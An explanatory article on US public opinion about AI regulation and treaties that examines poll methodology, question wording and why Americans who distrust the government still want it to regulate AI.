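# Public support for AI regulation and treaties alongside distrust of governments and rival countries

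## What do polls measure when they ask about AI rules, treaties and trust?

Most Americans tell pollsters that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worries them and that they want the government to regulate it. Most also doubt that the government can regulate it well, and many expect rival countries, especially China, to break any agreement that limits the technology. Pollsters use "advanced AI" loosely to mean the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

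Polls on the subject measure four different attitudes, and a figure for one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Pew Research Center (2026), which surveys a randomly recruited panel, found in June that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021, reached 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since. Because the question is about daily life, the answers can reflect irritation with chatbots as well as fear of catastrophe. Worry about AI also doesn't imply that people consider it urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

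Regulation means binding domestic rules on developing or using AI, as opposed to companies' voluntary commitments. A treaty, or international agreement, is a commitment between states to limit or supervise AI. It matters a good deal whether a pollster describes a treaty with rivals such as China or one among allies only.

Institutional trust is the belief that a body such as a government, company or agency is both able and willing to act in the public interest. A voter may think an agency is honest but not competent, or may think it is competent but expect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to regulate.

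Expected compliance is how likely a person thinks another country is to keep an agreement. A person's answer may depend on verification, which is inspection, monitoring or technical measurement that lets one party detect whether another is cheating.

A person can hold any mixture of views on AI's dangers, rules, treaties and governments. Someone may fear AI, want strict rules and think Congress can't write good ones. Someone equally afraid may oppose the same rules because they believe slowing AI at home would give a rival country the lead and the danger that goes with it (the race argument). A third person who rarely thinks about AI may still favor safety testing because it sounds sensible. Doubts about China can lead one voter to reject a treaty and another to want one with inspectors.

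Americans are answering these questions in a country that, at the end of 2026, has no comprehensive federal AI law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though a federal standard could follow. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that President Donald Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, but Congress has not passed it. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but saw no quick path to a law. Trump rejects a slowdown, using a version of the race argument. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)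 reports his view that the people who want brakes are trying to halt American progress "because we're leading China by a lot."

### Who answers

Pollsters build a probability panel by drawing people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, usually home addresses, and inviting them to join. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who sign up on their own or through advertisements or reward sites. Opt-in surveys are cheap and fast, and many published polling numbers on AI come from them.

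In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to about 30,000 adults, split among three probability panels and three opt-in samples, and compared their answers with 28 facts known from government data. Its report on the test, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, found that the probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. A sample from a marketplace that pools many opt-in panels was off by 6.4. Much of the error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. Among opt-in respondents, 8% answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. The probability panels did worse on turnout in the 2020 election, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points because politically engaged people are more likely to join.

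Pollsters disagree about whether the gap has since grown or closed. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to fellow pollsters in May, cited tests that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of responses on several online panels. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both opt-in and randomly recruited surveys, reply in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment no longer guarantees accuracy either.

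The margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population by luck alone. If 58% of a sample approve of a governor and the margin is 3 points, the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect. The design effect allows for weighting, the practice of counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on age, education and so on. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, interviewed 1,320 adults about AI. With p at 50% and no weighting, the formula gives 2.7 points. The survey's design effect of 1.67 raises that to about 3.5.

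AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, warns that the margin of sampling error applies only to probability samples, although sponsors of opt-in polls routinely print one. In AI polls, the margin also leaves out error from the question itself, which can be larger than the sampling error when the subject is unfamiliar.

### How the question is put

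A support item asks whether respondents support or oppose one proposal, without offering an alternative. A forced-choice item makes them pick one of two stated positions. Pollsters also ask whether people agree or disagree with a statement, but this format tends to overstate agreement because some people agree with whatever they read. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends a choice between alternatives for that reason.

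Mentioning a policy's downsides can change a poll's result more than the question's format does. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew they favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Neither figure is the true level of support, but the lower one is a better guide to what people will back once opponents start talking about the downsides. Public debate over most AI proposals has not reached that stage.

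### Reading one survey closely

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a good survey to practice on because the institute published every question in full. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, through Cint, a marketplace of opt-in panels. The main forced choices are below, and the remaining voters in each row were unsure.

| Options offered | Winner | Loser |
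|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Local data centers with AI guardrails or none allowed | Guardrails, 47% | None allowed, 38% |
| Local data centers with no AI rules or none allowed | None allowed, 57% | No AI rules, 21% |

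Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, so advocates and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite a majority. Together, the results put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. At least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. The proposed ban was temporary, to last until research shows that more powerful systems would be safe.

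The data-center questions isolate the effect of the alternative because the wording of the ban stayed the same. Support for the ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. It fell by about as much among Democrats (63% to 44%) as among Republicans (49% to 29%). The guardrails covered the AI systems and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills or water use. That may partly explain why 38% still wanted no data centers at all.

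The survey's opt-in sample supports some of these results better than others. Careless clicking on a two-way choice pulls the result toward an even split, so it cannot explain the 78% to 8% result. The 19-point fall is also fairly safe, because any slant in the sample affects both questions in much the same way. The 47% to 38% lead is less certain, since an error of 6 points in each share, the size Pew found for a marketplace sample, could erase it. Differences between parties are weaker still. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample. By the same calculation, the margin for comparing about 350 Democrats with about 340 Republicans would be roughly 10 points, even if the sample were random. The survey can therefore show that the parties are broadly alike on AI safety, but it cannot rank them.

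Wording is the bigger problem. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached," but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives little support to that description for the 78% to 8% result. The standards option mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI from evading human control, but no drawbacks. The no-regulation option puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users and doesn't mention faster innovation or competition with China.

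Other questions in the same survey do state the objections. Voters backed a formal review of new models by 65% to 19% even after being told it could create red tape and slow innovation. They backed mandatory safety tests by 71% to 13% after a similar warning, and government testing for national-security risks by 59% to 23%. These are different policies, so phrasing alone does not explain the gap between 78% and 59%. Still, it is safer to say that six or seven in ten voters support federal oversight than to say that nearly eight in ten do.

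The survey's highest numbers come from agree-or-disagree questions, its weakest format. In these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. 84% agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A voter who accepts the risk but wants Congress to stay out of it could not express that view. Few people would oppose an off switch when the question mentions no drawbacks, and agree-or-disagree questions encourage the automatic yes answers that inflate results in opt-in polls.

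The sponsor matters because it chooses the questions, their wording and which figures to emphasize. Above one chart, the institute claims that more than 65% of Republicans support every oversight measure it tested, but its own results show 62% support for required government review of new models and 61% for government-led safety standards. Both are solid majorities and the overstatement is small, but it favors the view in the report's title. The institute also cites a check from 2023, when it paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. Because YouGov used identical wording, the check helps show whether the institute's panel skewed the results, but not whether the questions were slanted.

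An older case shows how hard it is to attribute a difference between polls to wording. In spring 2023, after an open letter from technology leaders called for a pause on certain AI research, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause, depending on the version of the question. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 adults using more balanced wording and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one YouGov version gave a figure of more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities also included the view of leaders who disagreed. The researchers suggest that the more balanced wording may explain the lower support, but one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still found 60% support. The two polls also used different panels and statistical adjustments.

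Polls with similar wording can also get different results. Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question three months earlier, and 55% said yes. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two AI polls by different firms is therefore poor evidence that opinion has changed.

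None of the 35 questions in the 2026 survey measures trust in the federal government as a regulator or whether respondents expect other countries to comply. The closest is a standard question about the president's performance. Among Democrats, 94% disapproved of Trump's performance, and 67% wanted the federal government, which he runs, to set AI safety standards and judge whether companies meet them. At least six in ten Democrats must therefore have given both answers. However, disapproval of a president is narrower than distrust of a government, and the alternative to federal standards in the survey was to let AI companies set and check their own.

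## Do the people who want AI regulated trust the government to do it?

Most Americans who want AI regulated do not trust the government to do it. In February 2026, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In September, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Given these figures, about half of adults or more probably hold both views. Democrats now doubt the government more than Republicans do, the reverse of what Pew found in 2024.

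### How strong is the demand for rules?

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the margin of error as 3.5 points. When asked whether companies should have to meet safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," only 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac also offered four views on the pace of AI, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. Those 77% may have seen slower development as a benefit of the standards.

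Quinnipiac also found that 91% think it is important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who think it is very important. These figures are less informative because "guardrails" could mean anything from a content filter to a licensing law.

Quinnipiac's question about standards did not specify who would write and enforce them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked specifically about the government. From February 17 to March 20, it surveyed 1,330 adult citizens on a probability panel about whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough, with no middle option,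 and 74% said it was not, according to RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards*. The lack of a middle option probably explains part of the difference.

Many people who like AI also want more regulation. In the party and subgroup tables of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 83% of those who expect AI to have a very negative effect on the country say the government has done too little, as do 43% of the 84 people who expect a very positive effect. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less. Among frequent users of AI, 62% want more.

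The demand has also become somewhat more urgent. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026 the share was 21%, about level with crime and taxes but far behind the 61% who chose inflation.

More Americans want rules for AI than want the government to write them. Gallup found that 97% think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Only 54% said the US government should create the rules for private companies, and 53% said the companies should agree on a shared set, though respondents could endorse both. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of the 1,002 registered voters in a May Fox News poll considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet 51% thought the federal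 government should have a great deal of responsibility for it, slightly fewer than the 54% who would give that much to the tech industry.

### How many people hold both views?

Suppose a share a of the population holds one view and a share b holds another. The share that holds both is at least

overlap = a + b − 1

By Quinnipiac's figures, 86% of adults support required safety standards, and by Pew's, 67% doubt the government. Even if all of the 14% who don't support the standards also doubt the government, at least 53% of adults must hold both opinions. The share can't be higher than 67%, because only that many doubt the government. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 58%.

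At least 53 of the 86 supporters of safety standards, or about 62%, have little or no confidence in the government as a regulator.

The 53% is an illustration, because Pew and Quinnipiac questioned different people seven months apart. Confidence in the government may have changed between February and September. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, and sampling error in the two polls could move the 53% by roughly 3 points in either direction.

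The choice of question makes a larger difference. Replacing Quinnipiac's 86% with Annenberg's 65% lowers the minimum overlap from 53% of adults to 32%. Annenberg's question is a stricter test of whether people want regulation from a government they doubt, since supporters of "independent" standards may want little government involvement in them. Annenberg and Pew also interviewed people at about the same time, and both used probability panels. Even with the lower overlap, at least about half of the people who say the government has done too little (32 out of 65) also doubt that it can regulate AI effectively.

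Splitting the same two polls by party shows where support for regulation and distrust of the government are certain to overlap. Both organizations count independents who lean toward a party with that party.

| | Government has done too little | Little or no confidence in government | Hold both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77% | 74% | 51% to 74% |
| Republicans | 53% | 61% | 14% to 53% |

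So at least half of Democrats want more AI regulation from a government they doubt. We can't tell from these figures whether this combination is nearly as common among Republicans or quite rare.

To measure the overlap exactly, a pollster has to ask the same people both questions and publish how many gave each combination of answers. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, did the first of these in a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. At least about 47% must therefore have given both answers. This calculation doesn't depend on combining different samples, but disapproval of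 Trump is again only a stand-in for distrust of the government.

Navigator Research also asked, in one survey, whether people want more or less AI regulation and which three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Two-thirds (66%) want more regulation, and a third (33%) chose a new federal agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration as one of their three. At most half of those who want more regulation can therefore have chosen the agency. This is weaker evidence of distrust than Pew's question, because some of the others may trust the agency but prefer three other bodies.

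### Why did the parties trade places?

Pew asked about confidence in the government and in companies in 2024, under President Biden, and again in February 2026, under President Trump. The table shows the share who had "not too much" or no confidence.

| | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **US government to regulate AI effectively** | | |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
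| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| **US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
| All adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but by 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. Doubt rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, so the overall level changed little by comparison.

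The change of president most likely caused this shift. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump had been in office for only about two months, and his new administration had little record on AI to judge, but the partisan gap had already appeared. Democrats trusted the European Union more, at 54%, so they had evidently lost confidence in the US government rather than in regulation.

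In Pew's 2024 survey, 70% of people in the opposition party doubted the government, compared with 54% in the president's party. In 2026, the figures were 74% and 61%. Being in opposition seems to add around 15 points of doubt, but most people in the president's party are doubtful too. On this evidence, a Democratic president would probably restore some confidence among Democrats and lose some among Republicans, leaving a majority of the country unconvinced. Doubt also rose in both groups, by 4 and 7 points, which suggests that something besides the presidency is making people more skeptical, though two surveys are not enough to identify it.

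The claim that most of the president's own party doubts the government depends on how Pew worded the question. In its March 2025 survey, Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." rather than confidence in its government, and only 38% of Republicans expressed distrust.

Opinions of companies have also split along party lines. Republicans and Democrats were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026, even though elections don't change who runs the companies. Trump has made AI development a centerpiece of his economic agenda, so Democrats may now associate the industry with him. Pew's figures are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

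The president's party probably also has some effect on how much regulation people ask for. Respondents could take Annenberg's question as a judgment of the current government, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points. When Navigator asked whether people want more or less regulation, the gap was 13 points (74% to 61%). Some Democrats may be telling Annenberg that Trump has done too little, as they might on any subject. But the majority for regulation predates his current term. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% were on the "not far enough" side of a question about government regulation of AI and 21% were on the "too far" side.

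Annenberg found much more partisanship when it named politicians. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI, and 73% of Democrats said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the issues Annenberg tested (immigration, inflation and the economy all had gaps of about 75). But it was still nearly three times the gap over whether the government has done too little about AI, and majorities of both parties want the government to do more.

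### What do people think of Trump, Congress and the parties?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, which was the most common answer. Another 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job, and 21% trusted the Republican Party more. Given how many adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, at least 19% must hold that view and also trust neither party.

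The Democrats' 23% is well below the 42% of adults who told Annenberg that Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump. One reason may be that Annenberg offered only "better," "worse" and "about the same," with no way to reject both politicians. Someone who expected little from Democrats but even less from Trump could still answer "better."

Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on October 5. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Most voters held this view of the administration even though Trump and AI executives had announced voluntary safety measures at the White House on September 29, just before the poll. In the same poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported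 stricter government regulation.

About a third of Republicans in that poll faulted the Trump administration, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Since 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules, at least 28% of Republicans must have wanted them without faulting the administration. These voters may think the administration is already moving in the right direction, or they may not have connected Trump with the lack of rules.

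The Reuters/Ipsos question is also narrower than Pew's, because voters who say Washington isn't taking AI seriously are complaining about a lack of will, while Pew's question about regulating "effectively" covers competence too. A president who made AI safety a priority might win over voters who think the government isn't trying, but not those who doubt its ability to regulate AI.

Polls differ on Trump's handling of AI mostly because the share of people with no opinion varies. In September, AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved and 31% approved. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Among people who gave an opinion, about 68% disapproved in both polls.

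### Whom would people trust instead?

When pollsters offer a list of possible overseers, Americans tend to favor experts who work for neither the government nor the companies. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent checks on AI systems, surveyed 2,036 people nationally from August 28 to September 4, 2025. In its report *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 56% trusted independent subject-matter experts to ensure that companies develop AI with proper guardrails, compared with 50% for technology companies, 44% for state agencies and 42% for federal agencies.

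In its summary, Fathom also compares the 56% who trust experts with the 35% who trust "the federal government." In the detailed results, the 35% applies to elected officials in Washington. Regulators usually work in agencies, so the 42% who trust agencies is the better comparison, and it reduces the experts' lead from 21 points to 14.

Support for the experts is unusually even across the parties, at 59% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans and 48% of independents. Trust in federal agencies was 40% among Democrats, 50% among Republicans and 33% among independents. Experts could therefore be a safer choice for lawmakers who want a system that people still accept after the next election.

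Fathom has a stake in this result, because it wants policymakers to consider independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would check AI systems. But independent experts also came first in the Navigator survey in October 2026. When respondents were asked to pick three bodies, 48% included independent experts, ahead of a new federal agency (33%), AI companies (21%) and an international organization such as one run by the UN (21%). Another 17% trusted none of the listed bodies.

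"Independent experts" is also an easy answer to give, because respondents don't have to think about who would appoint and pay the experts or what would happen if a company ignored them. Gallup found that 72% want independent experts to run safety tests, while 54% want the government to make rules. These results suggest that people may want the government to have the legal power and someone else to do the technical judging.

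Polls disagree more about the companies. Fathom's 50% is far above the 24% who told Quinnipiac a year later that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none at all. Trust may have fallen over the year, but people may also think better of "technology companies" than of the executives who run AI firms. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

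Fathom and Pew nevertheless both found that the public had less faith in the federal government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it, which is awkward for advocates of regulation. But when Navigator offered a new agency instead of the existing government, respondents chose the agency more often than the companies, by 33% to 21%. The three surveys used different questions and formats, so the contrast is only suggestive, but people may well think better of a new agency than of the existing government.

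Government also does better when people are asked who should decide about AI rather than whom they trust. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, had a polling firm survey 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop AI that matches human experts, and AI that far exceeds them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the top three answers for both kinds were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

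Few people want the states to take the lead on regulating AI. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government (57% to 48%), even though they have the least confidence in the current one.

A government body that both parties control may have more appeal. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in early October that 74% of voters surveyed by the Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The gap between that figure and the 33% who chose a new federal agency in Navigator's survey is smaller than it looks, because Navigator's respondents had only three choices and could leave out an agency they would have accepted. The word "bipartisan"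 may also have raised the 74% figure, because many people trust neither party alone. The reversal in Pew's figures suggests that confidence in the agency would soon divide along party lines if a president could appoint its leaders without the other party's consent.

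## Why do people ask for rules from a government they distrust?

People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI if they expect unregulated companies to do more harm. This explanation fits the surveys best. People who trust the government don't seem to support AI rules much more than people who distrust it, though they are more willing to let the government write them. A rival theory is that distrust will erode support once the rules require sacrifices from voters, but AI surveys have hardly tested this so far.

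### Bad officials, worse businesses

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, asked why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. The four economists built a model in which citizens know that officials are corrupt and vote for regulation anyway. It works like this:

1. Families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. A share α of the population turns out civic.
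2. Anyone can start a business, which produces somewhere between 0 and 1. Civic owners harm nobody. Uncivic owners pollute or cheat, and each does harm e to society. Since e is greater than 1, their businesses always cost society more than they produce.
3. Citizens vote on whether a business needs official permission to open.
4. If it does, ordinary citizens serve as the officials. Civic officials can't tell honest owners from dishonest ones, so they refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permits. Civic owners won't pay, and the bribe that earns an official the most is 1/2, so only uncivic owners whose businesses produce more than that buy one.

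Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners, society's net output is

without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e

with regulation: (1 − α)²/2 × (3/4 − e)

Without regulation, everyone opens a business. The average business produces 1/2, and uncivic owners cause harm. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and the owner finds the bribe worth paying, which is true for half of those owners. Their businesses produce 3/4 on average.

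If e is 2, a society where nobody is civic loses 1.5 without regulation and 0.625 with it. Every official takes bribes, but having to pay them keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. A complete ban on private business would cut the loss to zero, so these citizens want more state control. If everyone is civic, society gains 0.5 without regulation and nothing with it. Regulation is the better option until about 73% of people are civic.

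Each situation also sustains itself. In a regulated society, parents have a reason to raise uncivic children, because uncivic people can collect bribes and buy permits while civic people do neither. Parents don't have this reason in a society where nobody needs a permit.

A voter could reason the same way about AI and conclude that a compromised regulator that stops some dangerous systems is better than none. But the model assumes that every uncivic business does equal harm, so it doesn't matter which ones the bribes keep out. In AI, the richest companies tend to build the most powerful systems and are also best placed to influence a regulator. A captured agency might restrict small firms while approving the systems that worry people most.

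Aghion and colleagues tested their model mainly with World Values Survey data on whether people in dozens of countries trust most other people. Across 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps an entrepreneur must complete to open a business. The Nordic and English-speaking countries combine high trust with few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically have low trust and many steps. The relationship does not hold among poor countries alone. In a smaller group of richer and post-communist countries, distrust also accounts for about a third of the variation in public support for government control of wages.

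Individual answers are more useful for the AI puzzle because they separate distrust of companies from distrust of officials. The survey asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, whether individuals or the government should take more responsibility for providing for people, with higher scores favoring the government. Those with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher than similar people in the same country, so they favored government responsibility slightly more. Those with no confidence in civil servants did not score lower. Their scores were 0.03 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

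*Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2015) used surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 countries and found that the effect of distrusting other people on support for intervention depends on how much confidence someone has in the state and in companies. Distrust can also make people's views more extreme in either direction. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) found that people in 68 democracies who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. Distrust of others might therefore lead one person to demand strict AI rules and another to reject them.

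Several polls suggest that Americans distrust the government more than they distrust AI companies, so greater distrust of the companies doesn't seem to explain why people ask for rules. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans in which 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. Fathom and Pew later found a similar ordering.

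People can trust a company more than the government without trusting it to police itself. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal came from either governments or technology firms, aimed at either safety or innovation, and applied either nationally or internationally. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China favored proposals from governments. Across all seven countries, even the half of respondents with more trust in technology companies leaned slightly toward government. Many people may think only governments have the authority to restrain the companies.

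### When support has a price

The political scientist Hetherington makes nearly the opposite prediction in *Why Trust Matters*. American policy moved to the right after the 1960s, although the public did not become more conservative. Hetherington argues that people lost faith in the federal government, which delivers most progressive policies, and so became less willing to support redistributive programs such as welfare and food stamps, and programs aimed at particular racial groups. Many voters pay for these programs while the benefits go to someone else, and voters who don't trust the government are reluctant to make that sacrifice.

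Hetherington and Rudolph, in *Why Washington Won't Work*, extend the argument beyond financial sacrifices to policies that go against people's principles. In an interview with Sides (2015), they give the example of President George W. Bush's foreign policy. Supporting it went against liberals' principles but not conservatives', and liberals who trusted the government were much more likely than those who didn't to back the Iraq war and higher defense spending. During the financial crisis, people's trust in government was unrelated to their support for tax cuts as a stimulus, but it was related to their support for deficits and higher spending, which many families saw as the opposite of what they were doing at home.

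Hetherington's theory predicts that trust in government should hardly affect support for AI regulation as long as voters expect companies to bear the cost. Trust should matter more if the rules mean higher prices, slower medical research or a smaller lead over China, and distrustful voters should be the first to withdraw their support. The theory conflicts with Aghion and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because their model depends on distrust of other people and businesses, while Hetherington's argument concerns distrust of the government. Someone who distrusts all three would have reasons both to support regulation and to oppose it.

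In research on climate policy too, support for regulation is associated with both trust in government and distrust of industry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people who trust the government are more willing to accept environmental policies, including burdensome taxes. It cites Fairbrother and colleagues (2019), who connect trust in incumbent politicians with support for fossil fuel taxes, but also Dietz and colleagues (2007), who found more support for limits on fossil fuel use among people with less trust in industry. The review reports the direction of these relationships but not their size, so we can't tell from it whether low trust would lose a climate policy a few supporters or its majority.

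A fuel tax is also an imperfect guide to AI regulation, because drivers pay it every time they fill up. Rules on the supply of fuel are a closer match, since they affect companies first. The review cites Rhodes and colleagues (2017), who found that people who trust the fuel industry are less supportive of such rules. On that evidence, opinions of AI companies may matter more than opinions of the government as long as voters don't notice the costs.

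### Doubting that officials can, or that they will

If people think officials are able but unwilling to regulate AI, they have good reason to demand rules as a way to pressure them, and distrust makes the demand more urgent. They have less reason to ask if they think officials are incapable of regulating AI, unless they hope for a new and better agency.

Bullock and colleagues analyzed a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted between May and July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in governments as part of the AI system averaged 3.09, while agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively averaged 4.79. Americans seemed to doubt the government's intentions more than its power. The gap between the averages probably exaggerates this difference, because only the question about power used an agree-or-disagree format, which tends to inflate agreement. Some respondents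 may also have taken "power" to mean legal authority rather than competence.

Few other polls on AI ask separately about doubts over a government's willingness and doubts over its competence. Zhang and Dafoe, for example, asked about managing AI in the public's interest, which is closer to willingness, and they recommend that future surveys also measure competence.

Wanting rules may cause people to distrust the government. In *Externalities and Distrust*, Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues propose a theory in which people who worry most about a harm blame the government for rules they find too lenient, while people who worry least resent having to comply. In a country with few AI rules, the worried group should be the larger source of distrust. These people would distrust the government because they think it regulates AI too little, which is consistent with wanting more rules.

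The word "government" may also explain part of the contradiction. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides that people trust individual agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington." A respondent might think of Congress or the president when asked about trust, and of something like a food inspector when asked about safety standards.

### Support that might not last

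Support for AI rules may also be shallow. If people agree to regulation because it sounds sensible and requires nothing of them, they can support it without considering their distrust of the government until they have to take a position on a real bill.

Hetherington and Rudolph see this pattern in President Barack Obama's health care reform and economic stimulus. Both began with wide public support but had lost much of it by the time Congress voted, a loss they attribute to low trust in government. Obama's opponents were also campaigning hard against both measures, so distrust may have made voters more receptive to the attacks rather than turning them against the measures by itself.

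Support for AI rules held up well when the AI Policy Institute warned voters about red tape and slower innovation, but those burdens fall first on companies. A better test of Hetherington's theory would describe a burden on respondents themselves, such as a higher price for an AI service or a delay in getting a new drug.

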